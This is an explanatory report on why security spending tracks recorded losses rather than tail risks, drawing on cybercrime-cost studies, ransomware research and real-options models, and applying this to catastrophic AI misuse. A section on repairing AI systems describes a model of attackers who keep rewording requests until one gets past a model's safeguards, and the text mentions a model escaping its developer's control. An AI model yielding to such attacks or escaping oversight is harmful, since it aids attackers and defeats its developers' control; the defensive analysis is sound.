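# Why security spending follows visible losses rather than tail risks, and what this means for AI

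## What are visible losses and tail risks, and who pays for security?

Security spending is the money that households, companies and governments spend to prevent deliberate harm, detect it in time and repair the damage. It pays for locks and night guards, software that scans card payments for signs of theft, and inspectors who check laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Nobody can afford every defence, so each buyer has to decide which harms to guard against and how much to spend on each.

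A common worry about those decisions is that the money goes to preventing the kinds of harm people have already suffered. Companies record losses every month from fraud and from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They buy defences against both. A biological weapon designed with the help of an AI model could do far more damage, but no company has yet recorded a loss from one, and it is much less clear who pays to prevent it.

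### Losses that leave a record and losses that do not

A visible loss happens often enough, and is recorded well enough, to appear in accounts, insurance claims or crime statistics. One example is card fraud, for which Britain's payments industry publishes figures every year. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, reports that fraud on internet purchases with UK cards came to £135 million in 2010.

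Some losses are only partly visible. The £135 million is a lower bound because it leaves out fraud that nobody notices and claims that banks wrongly refuse. Anderson and colleagues counted more than 100 sources of data on cybercrime and still found the statistics insufficient, since some losses go unreported while security vendors and agencies play up others. They were writing partly in response to an estimate by the defence contractor Detica, which experts widely disbelieved. It put the yearly cost of cybercrime to Britain at £27 billion, including £21 billion that companies supposedly lost to espionage and the theft of business secrets.

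Tail risk is the risk of a rare event that does far more harm than ordinary losses. The name refers to the thin end, or tail, of a probability distribution's graph, where the rare extremes sit. Some kinds of loss follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events make up much of the total, so past averages are a poor guide to future losses. If losses are $1 million a year for nine years and $1 billion in the tenth, a forecast based on the average of the first nine years would put the tenth year's loss at $1 million. The average over all ten years is about $100 million.

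Expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by its cost, puts both kinds of harm on one scale. It is usually given per year and is easy to calculate for house fires. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, gives the annual chance of a house fire as about 1 in 300. That figure is reliable enough for insurers to set prices and for governments to decide how many firefighters to hire. Catastrophes have few records to draw on, so any estimate has to rely on models and expert judgement, and it may well be too low.

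Security spending can also be reactive, paid after an attack has shown the need for a defence, or proactive, paid before. Reactive spending on a tail event can be enormous. The attacks of September 2001 cost at most $500,000 to carry out, and Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2008 the United States had spent over $3 trillion on defence and on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Societies may therefore spend heavily on a catastrophe that has happened and very little on one that has not. The Australian Treasury lecture gives a political reason: voters can see a government respond to a crisis, but a government that prevents one can point only to the absence of a disaster.

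### One company, two threats

The same two threats can look very different to a company and to everyone else. For example, a company with $20 billion in assets might lose $50,000 to fraud 1,000 times a year and bear all of that loss itself. It might also have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $500 billion of harm.

| | Fraud | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 1,000 incidents a year | 1-in-1,000 chance each year |
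| Cost of one event | $50,000 | $500 billion |
| Expected loss to society | $50 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Expected loss to the company | $50 million a year | $20 million a year |

The bottom right-hand figure is the company's own expected loss from the catastrophe. The catastrophe would take everything the company owns, but the company cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is the probability multiplied by its assets rather than by the full harm: 1/1,000 × $20 billion, or $20 million a year. The other $480 million a year falls on other people. Society's expected loss from the catastrophe is therefore ten times its expected loss from the fraud, while the company expects to lose two and a half times as much from the fraud as from the catastrophe.

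In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The $480 million is an externality of whatever the company does to create the risk. A company is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it could cause, which weakens the threat of being sued. Even a company with $20 billion is judgment-proof against a claim for $500 billion.

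The 1-in-1,000 chance is an assumption. Nobody has the records to calculate it, and a company facing those odds would have about a 90% chance of going a century without the event. The fraud column is also simplified. Anderson and colleagues suspected that British banks' reported fraud losses fell after 2008 partly because the banks had become more aggressive about passing the cost on to merchants and cardholders.

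Here the catastrophe stands for catastrophic AI misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or the failure of systems that a society depends on. The company can be a frontier developer, one that builds the most capable general AI models, and it "causes" the catastrophe if its model gives an attacker necessary help. The $500 billion is of the same order as the harm that OpenAI says it plans for. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for managing its most serious risks, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

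Lawmakers have set a much lower threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state law in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law counts a developer as "frontier" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places most of its duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

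The legal definition doesn't quite match catastrophic misuse, either. It includes a model escaping its developer's control without anyone meaning harm, but it covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A gang that steered a model step by step through an attack on a power grid would seem to fall outside it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the California law and European rules, does cover that case, since it lists the risk of enabling malicious actors to mount large-scale attacks on critical systems.

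### Who pays, and what for

The research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that worldwide spending on information security would rise from $213 billion in 2025 to $240 billion in 2026, with $121 billion going to software, $93 billion to services and $26 billion to network security. Gartner has since raised its 2026 forecast to $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*.

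Gartner's total doesn't show how much of the money guards against fraud and how much against catastrophe, because Gartner sorts spending by type of product rather than type of threat. Many defences do some of both. For example, a control that keeps a thief out of a power company's network may also keep out a saboteur. The total also leaves out police work and the safety research that AI developers do on their own models.

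Gartner (2026) separately forecasts spending on the security of AI systems at $2.8 billion in 2026, a little over 1 per cent of the larger total, and $4.8 billion in 2027. The money buys products that help a business use AI safely, for example by stopping outsiders from slipping hidden instructions to its AI agents. These products mainly benefit the business that pays for them, so the spending should not be counted as a budget against AI misuse.

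Companies pay for most of the security spending Gartner counts. They do so to protect their own money, data and ability to trade, along with whatever the law or a contract requires them to protect for customers. Anderson and colleagues describe the usual logic, in which a company may invest in protection to the extent that it reduces the company's own direct losses.

Insurers collect premiums and in return pay for the losses that a policy names, up to a limit. This works well for losses like house fires, which are frequent and mostly strike one policyholder at a time. Correlated losses strike many policyholders at once, so pooling them does not spread the risk. An insurer may respond with an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from coverage. It may also want a government backstop, a public promise to pay losses above the level that private insurers will carry. Insurers must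 also watch for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

AI developers pay to keep their models from doing harm, partly because the law now requires some of that work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the main items: alignment (training a model to act as its makers intend), sandboxing (running it in a sealed-off computer environment), safeguards that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. California requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law leaves the content of the plan largely to the developer and sets no minimum spending. Investors supply the capital in return for a share of future profits.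 They can lose only what they invest, and they have no general duty to protect the public.

Governments also pay for security, and their job is to protect the public as a whole, including from harms that no company has a reason to count. Anderson and colleagues argue that a government should consider indirect losses, such as lost trust in online banking, as well as victims' direct losses. It should then pay for collective defences like policing as long as each extra unit of spending prevents at least as much harm. OpenAI, a large AI developer, wants governments to do more. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on them to impose security requirements on developers and others, and to spur investment in cybersecurity, where it says maintenance and recovery have been underfunded for decades. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, since it also wants defenders to use advanced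 AI.

Charities spend donors' money on the causes their founders choose. They can fund work on a threat that nobody else will pay for, but they can also stop, because nothing obliges them to cover any particular risk.

Governments and charities matter so much here because protection from catastrophe is largely a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Companies and states are therefore both tempted to leave the paying to others. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, if one country pays for safer laboratories or stronger controls on AI models, every country is safer, but only that country bears the cost.

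### Two claims to test

The question is whether paying for security this way leaves the rarest and worst uses of AI without adequate defences. Answering it requires separate evidence for two claims.

One claim is about behaviour: organisations pay for defences against harms they have already seen and counted, but spend little on defences against harms of equal or greater expected loss that have left no record. Substantial spending ahead of any incident would be evidence against this claim. The California law is modest evidence of that kind. Legislators cited concern about what advanced AI could do, including help with biological attacks, and required developers to prepare. But the law requires plans and reports, and how much spending on defence will result is still an open question.

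The other claim is that this pattern leaves defences against catastrophic AI misuse underfunded. Underfunding means spending less than the harm avoided would justify, not just spending less than on fraud. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and cuts the chance of the catastrophe in the example by a tenth would spare society $50 million a year in expected harm, but spare the company only $2 million. A company that counts only its own losses will turn it down, and if nobody else pays, the defence is underfunded. If the same safeguard cost $60 million a year, society would do better without it, even if that left the world spending many times more on fraud. How much to spend depends on how far each extra dollar reduces the expected loss, not just on the size of that loss.

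People can also spend too much on security, or spend on the wrong things. The network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars on spam prevention. Anderson and colleagues concluded that for ordinary cybercrime people should spend less on precautions such as antivirus software and more on catching the criminals. The case for precautions is stronger where the first attack could kill thousands of people, because catching the attackers afterwards would not reverse those deaths.

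Finally, the word "leaves" in the claim about adequacy implies a cause, and the two-threat example gives some reason to doubt that it is the only one. The company in the example knows the exact probability and harm, yet it has only $20 million a year at stake out of $500 million. Better records of rare losses would help a company that underestimates the danger, but they would not change that $20 million.

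## Do organisations spend on security only after they have been hurt?

Organisations tend to spend more on security after they are attacked, but not only then. Firms with no reported attack also add defences, sometimes because rules require it and sometimes because a manager expects trouble. A sizeable share of victims, however, have no plans to spend more.

Most of the research concerns ransomware and data breaches, which are common enough for researchers to study many victims. It is good evidence about how organisations respond to a loss, but much weaker evidence about whether they were spending too little beforehand.

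### What ransomware victims bought afterwards

Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, studied 102 US organisations that publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. They matched each with an organisation of similar size in the same line of business that had reported no attack. They then used a commercial database of companies' installed IT products to compare the two groups in 2018, before any of the attacks, and in 2022, after all of them.

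Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change between the two years from the attacked group's change. The comparison group's change is used to estimate how the victims would have changed without the attack, so the remainder is the estimated effect of the attack.

The researchers focused mainly on how broad each firm's defences were. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts security work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. The database also sorts 507 security products into 12 categories. The researchers treated four of these categories as core: firewalls, controls on who can log in to what, protection for laptops and other devices, and software that collects and analyses security alerts.

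| Average per firm | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Extra gain for attacked firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core categories covered (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All categories covered (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Security products installed | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 1.51 (not significant) |

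The attacked firms and the others looked almost the same in 2018. By 2022 the attacked firms had added 0.47 more functions and 0.64 more core categories than the others, both statistically significant differences. The difference in the total number of products was not significant, but that estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to just over three extra products. The researchers also give this count less weight because a second firewall raises it without adding a new kind of protection.

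Firms that reported no attack added about 1.6 product categories, against 2.4 for the victims. If the victims would otherwise have grown by the same amount, roughly two-thirds of their expansion would have happened without the attack. Some of that shared growth may not be real, because the database changed its product classification and probably expanded its coverage between the two years. In the four core categories, the comparison group added nothing, so the victims' whole gain counts as a response to the attack.

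The result calls for caution because the study counts products rather than dollars and leaves out staff, although Hajizada and colleagues cite work by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) showing that firms hire more IT and security people after a breach. The study has only one year of data from before the attacks, so nobody can check whether the two groups were already following different trends. The comparison group may also include firms that paid a ransom quietly. If those firms bought more defences too, the true effect is larger than the measured one.

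It's also hard to tell whether the victims changed their security because they had learned from the attacks or because others pressed them to. They had disclosed the attacks, so customers, insurers and regulators could all have demanded improvements. The victims also shifted towards suppliers with large market shares and wide product ranges. They may have wanted better protection, or a choice that would be easy to justify if something went wrong again.

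### Interviews, cases and a survey from a decade earlier

*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) reports on a University of Maryland project funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The researchers interviewed eight executives in charge of security at telecommunications, power and financial companies. Those who gave figures put security at 3% to 12% of the IT budget, though firms disagreed about what to count. Virtually all eight said that security commonly gets a large injection of money after a breach.

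The executives were too guarded to provide much detail, so the researchers studied four companies whose breaches had made information public. They concluded that firms increase their security investment immediately and significantly after a major breach. They saw this as consistent with a "wait-and-see" approach, in which a firm may reasonably delay investing until it knows more about the threat. The evidence that investment increases is limited, because only one of the four cases includes figures for security spending before and after the breach.

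In the summer of 2014, JPMorgan Chase found that intruders had taken contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. That October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would probably double its yearly security spending of $250 million within about five years. The following April he promised an increase of nearly 80% over two years, which would bring spending to about $450 million. But the bank had announced the $250 million budget, and a security staff of about 1,000, before the breach. Dimon also said that cyberattacks had done no material harm to the bank's results, so the increase was not simply a reaction to lost money.

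Target, a US retailer, lost data on about 40 million payment cards in late 2013. Its finance chief told Congress that the company had already invested hundreds of millions of dollars in data protection over several years. The main spending Target announced after the breach was about $100 million for cards and card readers with security chips, which it said it had already planned and was now speeding up.

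Neiman Marcus, a luxury department store chain, also suffered a card theft in 2013. It reported three-year capital spending of $393.5 million in its last annual filing before disclosing the theft and $473.3 million in the next. These totals don't show whether security spending rose, because they include a new store, a distribution centre and the renovation of its main Bergdorf Goodman shop in New York, and disclosure rules did not require a separate figure for security. A better sign of change is that the company hired its first chief information security officer in November 2014.

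The fourth company, RSA, makes login tokens, small devices that generate a fresh code every minute. Hackers stole information about the tokens in 2011. RSA's parent company, EMC, took a $66.3 million charge that year for helping customers deal with the consequences, but did not disclose what it spent on its own defences.

The researchers chose these four large companies because their breaches were famous, and there is no comparison group. The survey by Gordon and colleagues partly makes up for this. They sent about 2,000 questionnaires to finance and information chiefs at roughly 1,600 organisations and received 171 usable replies, almost half from firms with fewer than 500 employees. A recent major breach was one of the strongest predictors of the share of the IT budget spent on security, along with firm size and whether the firm treated security as part of its financial controls.

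The researchers did not say how much a breach affected spending. The questionnaire asked executives how far they agreed that a recent breach was a critical determinant of spending, so the finding partly reflects what they believed about their own motives. About 10% of firms replied, and those that did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The 2026 ransomware study is stronger evidence for the same basic point because it is based on what firms installed.

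### Victims who don't plan to spend more, and firms that spend early

In IBM's 2024, 2025 and 2026 surveys of breached organisations, at least a third did not say that they would spend more on security. The share planning to invest after a breach was 63% in 2024 and 49% of 600 organisations in 2025 (IBM, 2025), then 64% of 602 in 2026 (IBM, 2026). Some of the others may have judged their defences adequate or changed how they used an existing budget, and the percentages don't distinguish these cases from neglect.

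Spending plans rose and fell with the size of the losses. The average cost of a breach fell to $4.44 million in the 2025 survey, the first decline in five years, and rose to $4.99 million in 2026. This fits Shaikh and Siponen's (2024) finding, cited by Hajizada and colleagues, that firms invest more after costlier breaches. But these are only a few yearly figures from changing samples, and many other things changed over the same period.

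IBM also has the most direct evidence of spending before an incident. The Ponemon Institute, which runs the surveys for IBM, contacted the 602 organisations again in May 2026, and 456 replied. Of these, 356 had heard about the hacking abilities of new AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos. IBM reported that 85% planned to increase security spending after learning of such abilities, compared with 64% that planned to do so after a breach.

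It is unclear whether the 85% refers to all 456 organisations or only the 356 that knew about the models. If it refers to the smaller group, about 300 organisations planned an increase, or roughly two-thirds of those that replied. That is still a lot of buyers reacting to a capability rather than a loss. But all of them had recently suffered a breach, so the result doesn't show what other firms would do. Some respondents may also have counted an increase they were already planning. These are stated plans, and IBM sells security products.

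Firms also react to other firms' losses. In June 2011, after hackers had used information stolen from RSA against Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, RSA admitted how serious the theft had been. Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Citigroup all said they planned to replace their RSA tokens as soon as possible. They were responding to a supplier's breach and an attack on another customer, not to any reported loss of their own.

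The evidence on breaches at competitors is thinner. The Maryland questionnaire asked whether a highly visible breach at another firm had driven spending, but Gordon and colleagues did not publish the result. Shao, Siponen and Liu (2020), cited by Hajizada and colleagues, found that Finnish information security managers follow one another when choosing security products. Copying a competitor's purchases is not quite the same as reacting to its breach, though one could easily lead to the other.

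Rules can also make firms spend on security without any incident. Hajizada and colleagues cite case studies by Weishäupl, Yasasin and Schryen (2018), who found that compliance obligations often drive security investment, while firms learn what works in an ad hoc, largely reactive way. A few of the Maryland executives counted satisfying auditors among the benefits of security spending. But compliance does not guarantee protection. Assessors certified in September 2013 that Target met about 300 requirements for handling payment cards, and the theft began that November.

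Compliance spending is proactive for a firm that has never suffered a loss, but the rules often respond to losses elsewhere, in this case card theft. JPMorgan's budget before its breach is similar, because banks constantly face attempted theft and can be responding to visible losses even when they spend heavily before their own worst incident. Most of this evidence therefore counts against the idea that each firm waits for its own loss, but much less against the broader claim that spending follows losses somebody has already suffered and recorded. The main exception is the plans prompted by new AI models, and even those concern an expected increase in a familiar kind of attack.

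### Were they spending too little before?

Firms that buy more security after an attack were not necessarily buying too little before it. An attack can teach a firm that the danger is greater than it thought, in which case its earlier spending was reasonable given what it knew. Or managers may overreact to a frightening event and buy more than they need. The ransomware study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measures what firms installed, not what the products were worth to them.

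Hajizada and colleagues cite two studies that support spending early. Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023) found that adopting security products before an incident significantly reduces the chance of a data breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that proactive investment by healthcare organisations led to fewer later breaches and was more cost-effective than reactive investment. These findings are a reason to suspect that some firms wait too long. They do not show that firms without a past incident generally spend too little, because they do not establish how much loss an extra dollar would prevent at those firms.

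Hajizada and colleagues find the state of ordinary defences troubling. In 2022, only 2% of the sites in their database had products covering all five security functions, though the database may miss some products. Low coverage is a warning sign, but a small office may not need a separate product for each function, and some firms manage recovery with ordinary backups. Firms may also underspend because they neglect harm to others. The Maryland executives said their firms gave such harm little or no weight.

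There is also evidence that some spending is too high. Anderson and colleagues compared losses with the cost of defence for three groups of crime in 2012:

- Tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year, and defence and enforcement cost much less than the amounts stolen.
- Payment card fraud and similar crimes cost a few tens of dollars, with defence costs broadly comparable to losses.
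- Crimes that exist only because of the internet, such as fake antivirus software, earned criminals perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen, while indirect losses and defence together cost at least ten times as much.

Their estimates for online banking show the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Criminals took roughly $690 million a year worldwide through fake websites and malicious software, and banks spent about $1 billion on technical countermeasures. The researchers also estimated that, worldwide, $3.4 billion went to antivirus software, about $10 billion to companies' general cyber defences and only $400 million to law enforcement against cybercrime. Many of these numbers are rough, and the researchers said that only the order of magnitude of the $10 billion figure was probably right.

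*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise and found similar results. New computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the hijacked computer networks and other infrastructure behind those crimes and payment fraud cost tens of dollars. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012 but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments.

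An organisation can spend more on security than it loses without wasting money. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on security and still loses $1 million to crime. The spending is worthwhile if the company would otherwise have lost $20 million, and wasteful if it would have lost $5 million. Actual losses can't show which is true, because they already reflect the effect of the defences.

Anderson and colleagues have a better argument for overspending: a cheaper alternative exists. A small number of gangs are behind many of the incidents, so arresting them could prevent more crime than persuading millions of people to buy antivirus software. An individual company cannot have the gangs arrested, so it buys the software, which can be sensible for the company even though the overall result is inefficient. The researchers' advice to shift money from precautions to policing therefore gives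 a company no reason to wait for an attack before protecting itself.

The case for spending less is strongest for crimes that cause small, frequent losses, and weaker for ransomware. Some of the largest losses in the 2019 study came from malicious software such as the NotPetya worm, which state actors released and which caused some companies large losses as a side effect. Anderson and colleagues wrote that they had to decide whether such losses counted as cybercrime. Leaving them out would make ordinary defences look like poorer value, since prompt software updates can stop worms as well as thieves.

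## When is it rational to wait for an attack before paying for defence?

Waiting makes sense when a company can survive the attacks it learns from and can quickly move money to where they occur. It then avoids paying for defences it never needed, and it can use its losses to decide which ones to buy. This is a good argument for holding back part of a card-fraud budget, but it fails for threats where the first attack does most of the harm.

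### What a company gains by not spending yet

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn proposed the "wait-and-see" approach to security spending in 2003. They borrowed the idea from the theory of real options, in which the freedom to postpone an investment has its own value. Gordon and colleagues revisited the 2003 example in their 2015 report.

A company could spend the last $1 million of its security budget on consultants. The fee is the same whether they start now or in a month, and they don't give refunds. Their work would prevent losses of either $200,000 or $40,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will know which after one month.

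- If the company hires them now, it expects to save $120,000 a month, or $1.44 million over the year. After the fee, the expected gain is $440,000.
- If it waits a month and finds that the savings are $200,000 a month, it hires them for the other 11 months and gains $1.2 million. If they are $40,000 a month, it keeps its money. The expected gain is $600,000.

Waiting is therefore worth $160,000 more. The company gives up a 50% chance of saving $200,000 in the first month, but avoids a 50% chance of losing $520,000 on consultants it doesn't need. The security chief, who would answer for any breach, wants to hire the consultants immediately, and the finance chief is right to refuse.

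Waiting is valuable because the company doesn't know how much the consultants will save it and can't get its money back. With a full refund, it could hire them immediately and cancel if the savings proved small.

Better information can also replace waiting. Gordon and colleagues imagined that the company joins a group of firms that share details of their breaches and can then predict the size of the savings with 85% accuracy. It should hire at once if the prediction is high and wait if it is low, which raises its expected gain to $646,000. Hiring at once on a high prediction is worthwhile as long as the accuracy is above 72%. In *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity*, Cai and Zhao (2023) found that shared information makes a firm more likely to postpone spending when it suggests a small benefit, and less likely when it suggests a large one.

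*An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) points out that the 2003 example is only an illustration, and that the defender in it can learn only by waiting for an incident that isn't catastrophic. The paper's own formal model concerns a firm deciding when to shut down a project that attacks have made costly. Uncertainty again favours waiting, because the cost of attacks may fall. But in this model that cost changes continuously, without jumps, so the firm always has time to act before the damage becomes extreme.

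### An attacker who picks the cheapest way in

The company in the consultant example has only one defence to consider. Most companies face many possible attacks and don't know which will come. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled that problem in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, which works as follows:

1. A defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 threats, each with its own defence. The defender knows what every defence costs.
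2. The defender has only an estimate of what each threat would cost an attacker to carry out. The cheapest has an expected cost of $15,000, and each of the others is $1,000 dearer than the last, up to $39,000. The true costs may be in a different order.
3. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest threat still open and attacks only if it is profitable.
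4. An attack costs the defender $25,000 and reveals a weak point. A defender who can act again may block that threat, and the attacker then looks for the next cheapest.

Without uncertainty, the defender knows which threats to block. If the attacker gains the $25,000 that the defender loses, attacks that cost up to $25,000 are worth attempting. There are 11 of these, so the defender blocks them all and the attacker gives up.

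Böhme and Moore then raised the uncertainty about attack costs from 0 to 8 and compared a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can buy more in later rounds.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single chance to act** | | | | |
| Best number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
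| **Later chances to act** | | | | |
| Best number of advance defences | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

At level 1, a defender who can add defences later buys 9 in advance instead of 12. It suffers more attacks but earns a higher return, because it wastes less money on threats that never come. This is the best case for reactive spending, since a company that suffers some breaches may be managing its money better than one that suffers almost none.

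At level 4 in Böhme and Moore's table, a defender with a single chance can't tell which threats to block and blocks none, while a defender who can act later buys 7 defences in advance. Being able to react therefore leads to more early protection in this case. Cai and Zhao likewise found that the option to defer reduces a firm's immediate spending but keeps it from investing nothing. The best policy in Böhme and Moore's table is never pure waiting, and even at level 8 the defender buys 3 defences before any attack.

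British card fraud fits the model well. When banks introduced chip cards with PINs, they correctly expected less fraud with lost and stolen cards inside the UK, but they didn't foresee how quickly criminals would change tactics. Criminals cloned British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, and fraud on remote purchases rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments. Starting earlier might have saved money, but only if the banks had known where the fraud would go.

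The losses in the model are small, however. Each attack costs $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset, while the asset's 5% return is worth $50,000, so a defender can survive being wrong many times. If one of the 25 threats could destroy the whole asset, that attack would cost as much as 40 ordinary ones, and the defender would have no asset left on which to use what it had learned.

Böhme and Moore also assume that the attacker stops when attacks are no longer profitable, which is reasonable for thieves but not for someone who wants to kill people. Their defender counts only its own losses, and they note that governments may have to correct for the harm that low spending does to others. They also found that when uncertainty is moderate, large up-front costs raise the number of defences it is best to put in place in advance, which matters for any defence that takes years to build.

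### A defender who learns from every attack

Böhme and Moore assume that the defender has a full list of threats, but Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) that a defender can do well without one.

In their model, an attacker moves through a system step by step, for example from a public website to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and each dollar spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. The attacker sees this division before choosing a route. The defender learns that a step exists only when an attacker uses it, and never learns what the attacker's targets are worth.

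After each attack, the defender moves some of its budget towards the steps the attacker used and away from those that nobody has attacked. It takes all past attacks into account, because moving everything to the site of the latest attack would leave the rest of the system open.

Barth and colleagues compared this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance, picks the best division of the budget and sticks to it. They proved that, over many rounds, the attacker's average profit against the learning defender approaches its average profit against the best fixed defence. The result holds for any sequence of attacks, even irrational ones. A defender who knows almost nothing at the start can therefore make up for it by learning from attacks.

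For any number of rounds, the theorem also limits how far the attacker's average profit per round can exceed its profit against the best fixed defence. In a system with 100 steps, where each dollar the defender spends on a step costs the attacker an extra dollar, the limit is 1.6% of the defender's budget after 10,000 rounds and about 21% after 100. After one round it is about seven times the budget, which is too high to offer any protection.

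Reacting to attacks can even beat planning for them if the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose a system has ten equally exposed targets and the attacker wants only one. A planner who doesn't know which one spreads the budget evenly, and the attacker earns ten times as much per dollar as it would if the planner had spent the whole budget on that target. A reactive defender finds the right target by watching the attacks. Barth and colleagues give the similar example of a software company with five equally severe flaws, which may do better to put more effort into the one criminals are exploiting.

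Barth and colleagues name two conditions for their result:

- No single attack is catastrophic. The defender can survive several and use what it learns from them.
- The budget is liquid, meaning that the defender can move it without penalty. A security chief can do this by taking staff off firewall rules and putting them on database controls.

The defender must also be able to see the attacks, so the result doesn't cover thefts that nobody notices. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reacting is a poor way to deal with catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. Their theorem concerns the attacker's profit rather than the victim's loss. The two are often close in card fraud, but an attack that earns nothing can still do enormous damage.

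A more recent model has a similar limit. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assumed that each attack makes another more likely for a while, and found that spending that rises after an attack consistently beats spending at any constant rate. The firm they modelled faces about 60 attacks a year and loses $10,000 on average from each successful one. The best policy depends only on that average, so it would be the same for a firm that loses exactly $10,000 every time and one that loses almost nothing in most breaches and $1 billion in one out of every 100,000. Callegaro and colleagues note that the extremes would matter if the firm's objective were not simply to minimise expected costs.

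### Repairing AI systems after an attack

Reactive spending also pays for repair, which can discourage attackers by cutting short their gains. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems, where an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one gets past the safeguards. In the model, the defender pays for testing to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and for incident response to close them after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search.

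An attacker earns money for as long as a weakness stays open. The attacker gives up once the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, multiplied by the rate at which the defender repairs break-ins, is high enough. Doubling the speed of repair therefore deters attacks as much as doubling the rate of discovery. If testing is expensive and repair is cheap, a company can sensibly put most of its extra money into repair.

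*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) models detectors that sometimes give wrong signals and finds that the best share of the budget for prevention rises as the detectors improve. This limits how far better monitoring can replace prevention, and a company that can spot attacks more reliably may have less reason to hold money back for recovery.

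Majumdar and Chavan also showed that repeatedly finding and fixing weaknesses eventually closes them all if the number of possible attacks is finite, testers always have some chance of finding each remaining weakness, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 1,000 weaknesses and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to close them all with 95% probability. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for instance because the system accepts longer inputs, the defender eventually blocks any particular attack but may never have all of them blocked at once. Reports of real incidents help the defender prevent a repeat, but only after the first incident has done harm.

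In the model, the defender's loss accrues for as long as the system stays compromised. This fits the case of an attacker who is reading a company's files through its AI assistant, since closing the hole stops the loss. It doesn't fit the case of an attacker who has used an AI model to help design a pathogen, because the attacker already has the answer even if the developer blocks that request the next day.

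### Four threats and two conditions

The table applies Barth and colleagues' conditions to four kinds of attack. The answers are judgements, and those in the middle two rows depend heavily on who the victim is.

| Threat | Can the defender survive an attack and learn from it? | Can money move quickly enough afterwards? | Case for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Yes, thousands of times a year | Mostly | Strong |
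| Ransomware | Usually, but not always | Partly, as backups must already exist | Limited |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Small ones, yes; a long national blackout, perhaps not | Often not, as equipment takes time to replace | Weak |
| Engineered pandemic | No, the first could kill millions | No, as vaccines and stockpiles take too long | None |

The case for waiting is strongest for fraud, because a bank sees many small losses and can change its screening rules or move investigators soon after a new trick appears. Some defences against fraud take longer, such as replacing every card reader in a chain of shops, and those are worth starting earlier.

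Ransomware victims often recover, and the last section showed that many buy better defences afterwards. But a company that lacked the backups it needed when it was attacked can't go back and make them. Some victims also provide essential services. Chronopoulos and colleagues mention the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which delayed patients' treatment.

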